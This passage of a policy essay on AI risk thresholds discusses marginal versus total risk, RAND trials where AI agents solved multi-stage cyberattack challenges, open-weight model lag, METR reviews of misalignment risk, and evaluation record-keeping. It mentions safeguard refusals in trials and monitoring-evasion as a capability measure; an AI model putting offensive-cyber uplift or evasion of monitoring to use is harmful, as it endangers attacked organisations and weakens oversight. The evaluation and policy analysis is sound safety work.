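The policy does require Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks "even if our marginal contribution to overall ecosystem risk may be relatively limited". If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than making promises a company won't keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Both assessments seem fair, so outsiders can't rely on the policy alone to stop a release.

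### How a year changed RAND's result

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges, half with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without AI. The challenges included three complete attacks, each with several stages.

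Most of the measured gains from AI access in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 percentage points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If about half the participants had succeeded, two groups of 78 could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more, and novices made up only part of each group. The trial also tested the models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. To measure capability alone, evaluators need a version that rarely refuses, which OpenAI's framework requires for its own tests.

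RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, which lets a model run commands by itself, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025.

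The challenges stayed fixed, so this is clear evidence of an absolute gain. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models, since the agents could also run commands without waiting for a person. RAND also did not repeat the trial with novices. It assumed that non-experts can install Claude Code and give it simple instructions, which seems reasonable, and concluded that they can now carry out these attacks.

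RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. Anyone who read only the trial in June would have learned that AI gave little reliable uplift, though publicly available agents could already solve all of the challenges. If evaluators now use those agents as the baseline, no future model can show any uplift in success on these challenges, though it could solve them faster or more cheaply.

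### How fast the baseline rises

*Open-weight models* are models that anyone can download and run. Their developers can't withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards, so once one is released, attackers will always have at least its capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

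AISI estimated the gap by matching each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there are fewer long attacks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

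A shrinking gap between closed and open models can make the frontier look less dangerous on a marginal measure, even when both groups have improved. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, closed models with a 10-month lead can handle tasks 4.4 times as long as open models can. With a 4-month lead, they can handle tasks only 1.8 times as long.

The date of the comparison can also decide the result. In the earlier example, the new model had a margin of 10 points over public models. If its developer waits five months, and in that time someone releases an open model that gets people to 53%, the margin falls to 2 points, although the uplift over 2021 tools is still 45 points.

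The leading open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shared, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI doesn't expect its estimate to predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

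### The case for using the margin

A safeguard is only worth having if it changes what happens. If attackers can already reach 53% with a model they can download, withholding one that would get them to 55% prevents very little. It also denies the better model to legitimate users, including network defenders.

Defenders' gains could outweigh the harm. Suppose the new model would raise the success rate of attacks from 45% to 55% if nothing else changed, but defenders can use it to find and repair enough weaknesses to bring the rate down to 35%. Releasing the model would then make people safer, but a test that measures only attack would show a 10-point increase in danger. Sperisen and colleagues make the same point about their own challenges, which leave out any help that AI gives defenders.

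Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An absolute threshold also stops helping with decisions once everyone has crossed it, because every new model gets the same result.

### The case for using the total

The table of four releases shows the main weakness of the marginal argument. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added no more than 12 points, but together the four models added 45. No single release looks important enough to stop, so nobody decides whether the total increase is acceptable.

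The baseline also includes models that the developers themselves released. Anthropic defines marginal analysis relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" is the right condition. A company shouldn't be able to justify its fourth model by pointing to its third. A rival's closed model isn't unavoidable either, since its owner can restrict or withdraw it. If people reach 55% with the new model, 45% with existing closed models and 30% with open ones, the new model's margin over what attackers are certain to have is 25 points, rather than the 10 points measured against closed models.

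Defenders' gains may not reach everyone. Suppose four fifths of organisations use the new model to improve their security, which cuts attackers' success rate against them to 30%. The remaining fifth do nothing and face a success rate of 55%. The average falls from 45% before the release to 35%, but attackers who can choose their targets will go for the organisations that did nothing. In its follow-up, RAND found it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon, which suggests that this danger is real. Defenders' gains may also be temporary if attackers learn to use the same model better.

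The second argument is stronger for deciding when a threshold has been crossed, because a trigger that depends on rivals might never go off, but the first is stronger for deciding what to do next. A developer can keep a fixed-task or dated threshold as the trigger and consider the margin when it chooses safeguards. It should publish the total uplift since the baseline date next to the latest margin, so that readers see the 45-point total as well as the 10-point margin. Any claim that defenders gain more than attackers should come from a test that includes both, such as a cross-table.

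### When safety depends on what a model can't do

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their conclusion rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

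The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough. A developer who uses this argument therefore needs a fixed test and a result at which they will stop relying on the argument.

The second part, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. The review also shows that a written threshold can leave room for disagreement about whether a particular model has passed it.

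### A fixed measure can miss the gain that matters

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower values are better. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss on a fixed set of text doesn't depend on any opponent, which makes it a plausible basis for a threshold.

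Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply but identified three drawbacks. The most important is that loss doesn't include what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them skills such as writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for several models, with a general capability index called AECI:

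| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. A frozen reference must therefore respond to the capability the threshold is meant to control.

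A limit on loss has other drawbacks. Developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two curves but not their levels, just as they can't compare rating levels between two pools that share no players. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

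### A minimum record for each evaluation

A result can support a threshold for several years only if later evaluators can tell exactly what it was compared with. The table lists the minimum information they need, filled in for the invented test at the start of this section.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | The unchanged tasks, opponent or human result | Task set A, on which 10% of people succeed with 2021 tools |
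| Current opponent | The best rival, defence or public model on the test date | Best public model, with which 45% succeed |
| Budget | Time, tokens, money and attempts for each side, and whether safeguards were on | 8 hours and $100 per person, safeguards off |
| Noise | Sample sizes and the margin of error on each difference | 390 people per group; uplift of 45 ± 6 points over 2021 tools and 10 ± 7 over the public model |
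| Comparators | Date, exact version, settings and software for each | Saved model files and software, tested 3–14 November 2026 |
| Replacement rule | When to add a new anchor and how to link it to the old one | Add harder tasks when the best systems reach 90%, and run three older models on both sets |

Evaluators should also reset every target between attempts and record that they did. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target system. Without a reset, the second model's score includes some of the first one's work.

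When evaluators replace a worn-out anchor, they also need to convert the threshold. Suppose a developer has promised to act when people reach 35% on task set A, and older models that help people reach 35% on set A help them reach 15% on the harder set B. The threshold on set B should be 15%. Evaluators should fix that number before they test the new model, because once they know its score, they may be tempted to choose a conversion that keeps the score below the threshold.

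Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the thresholds that the company has revised since its previous report, including those for automated research and novel weapons. A developer that revises a threshold should apply both the old and new definitions to the same models. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers will know that the different result comes from the change in definition.
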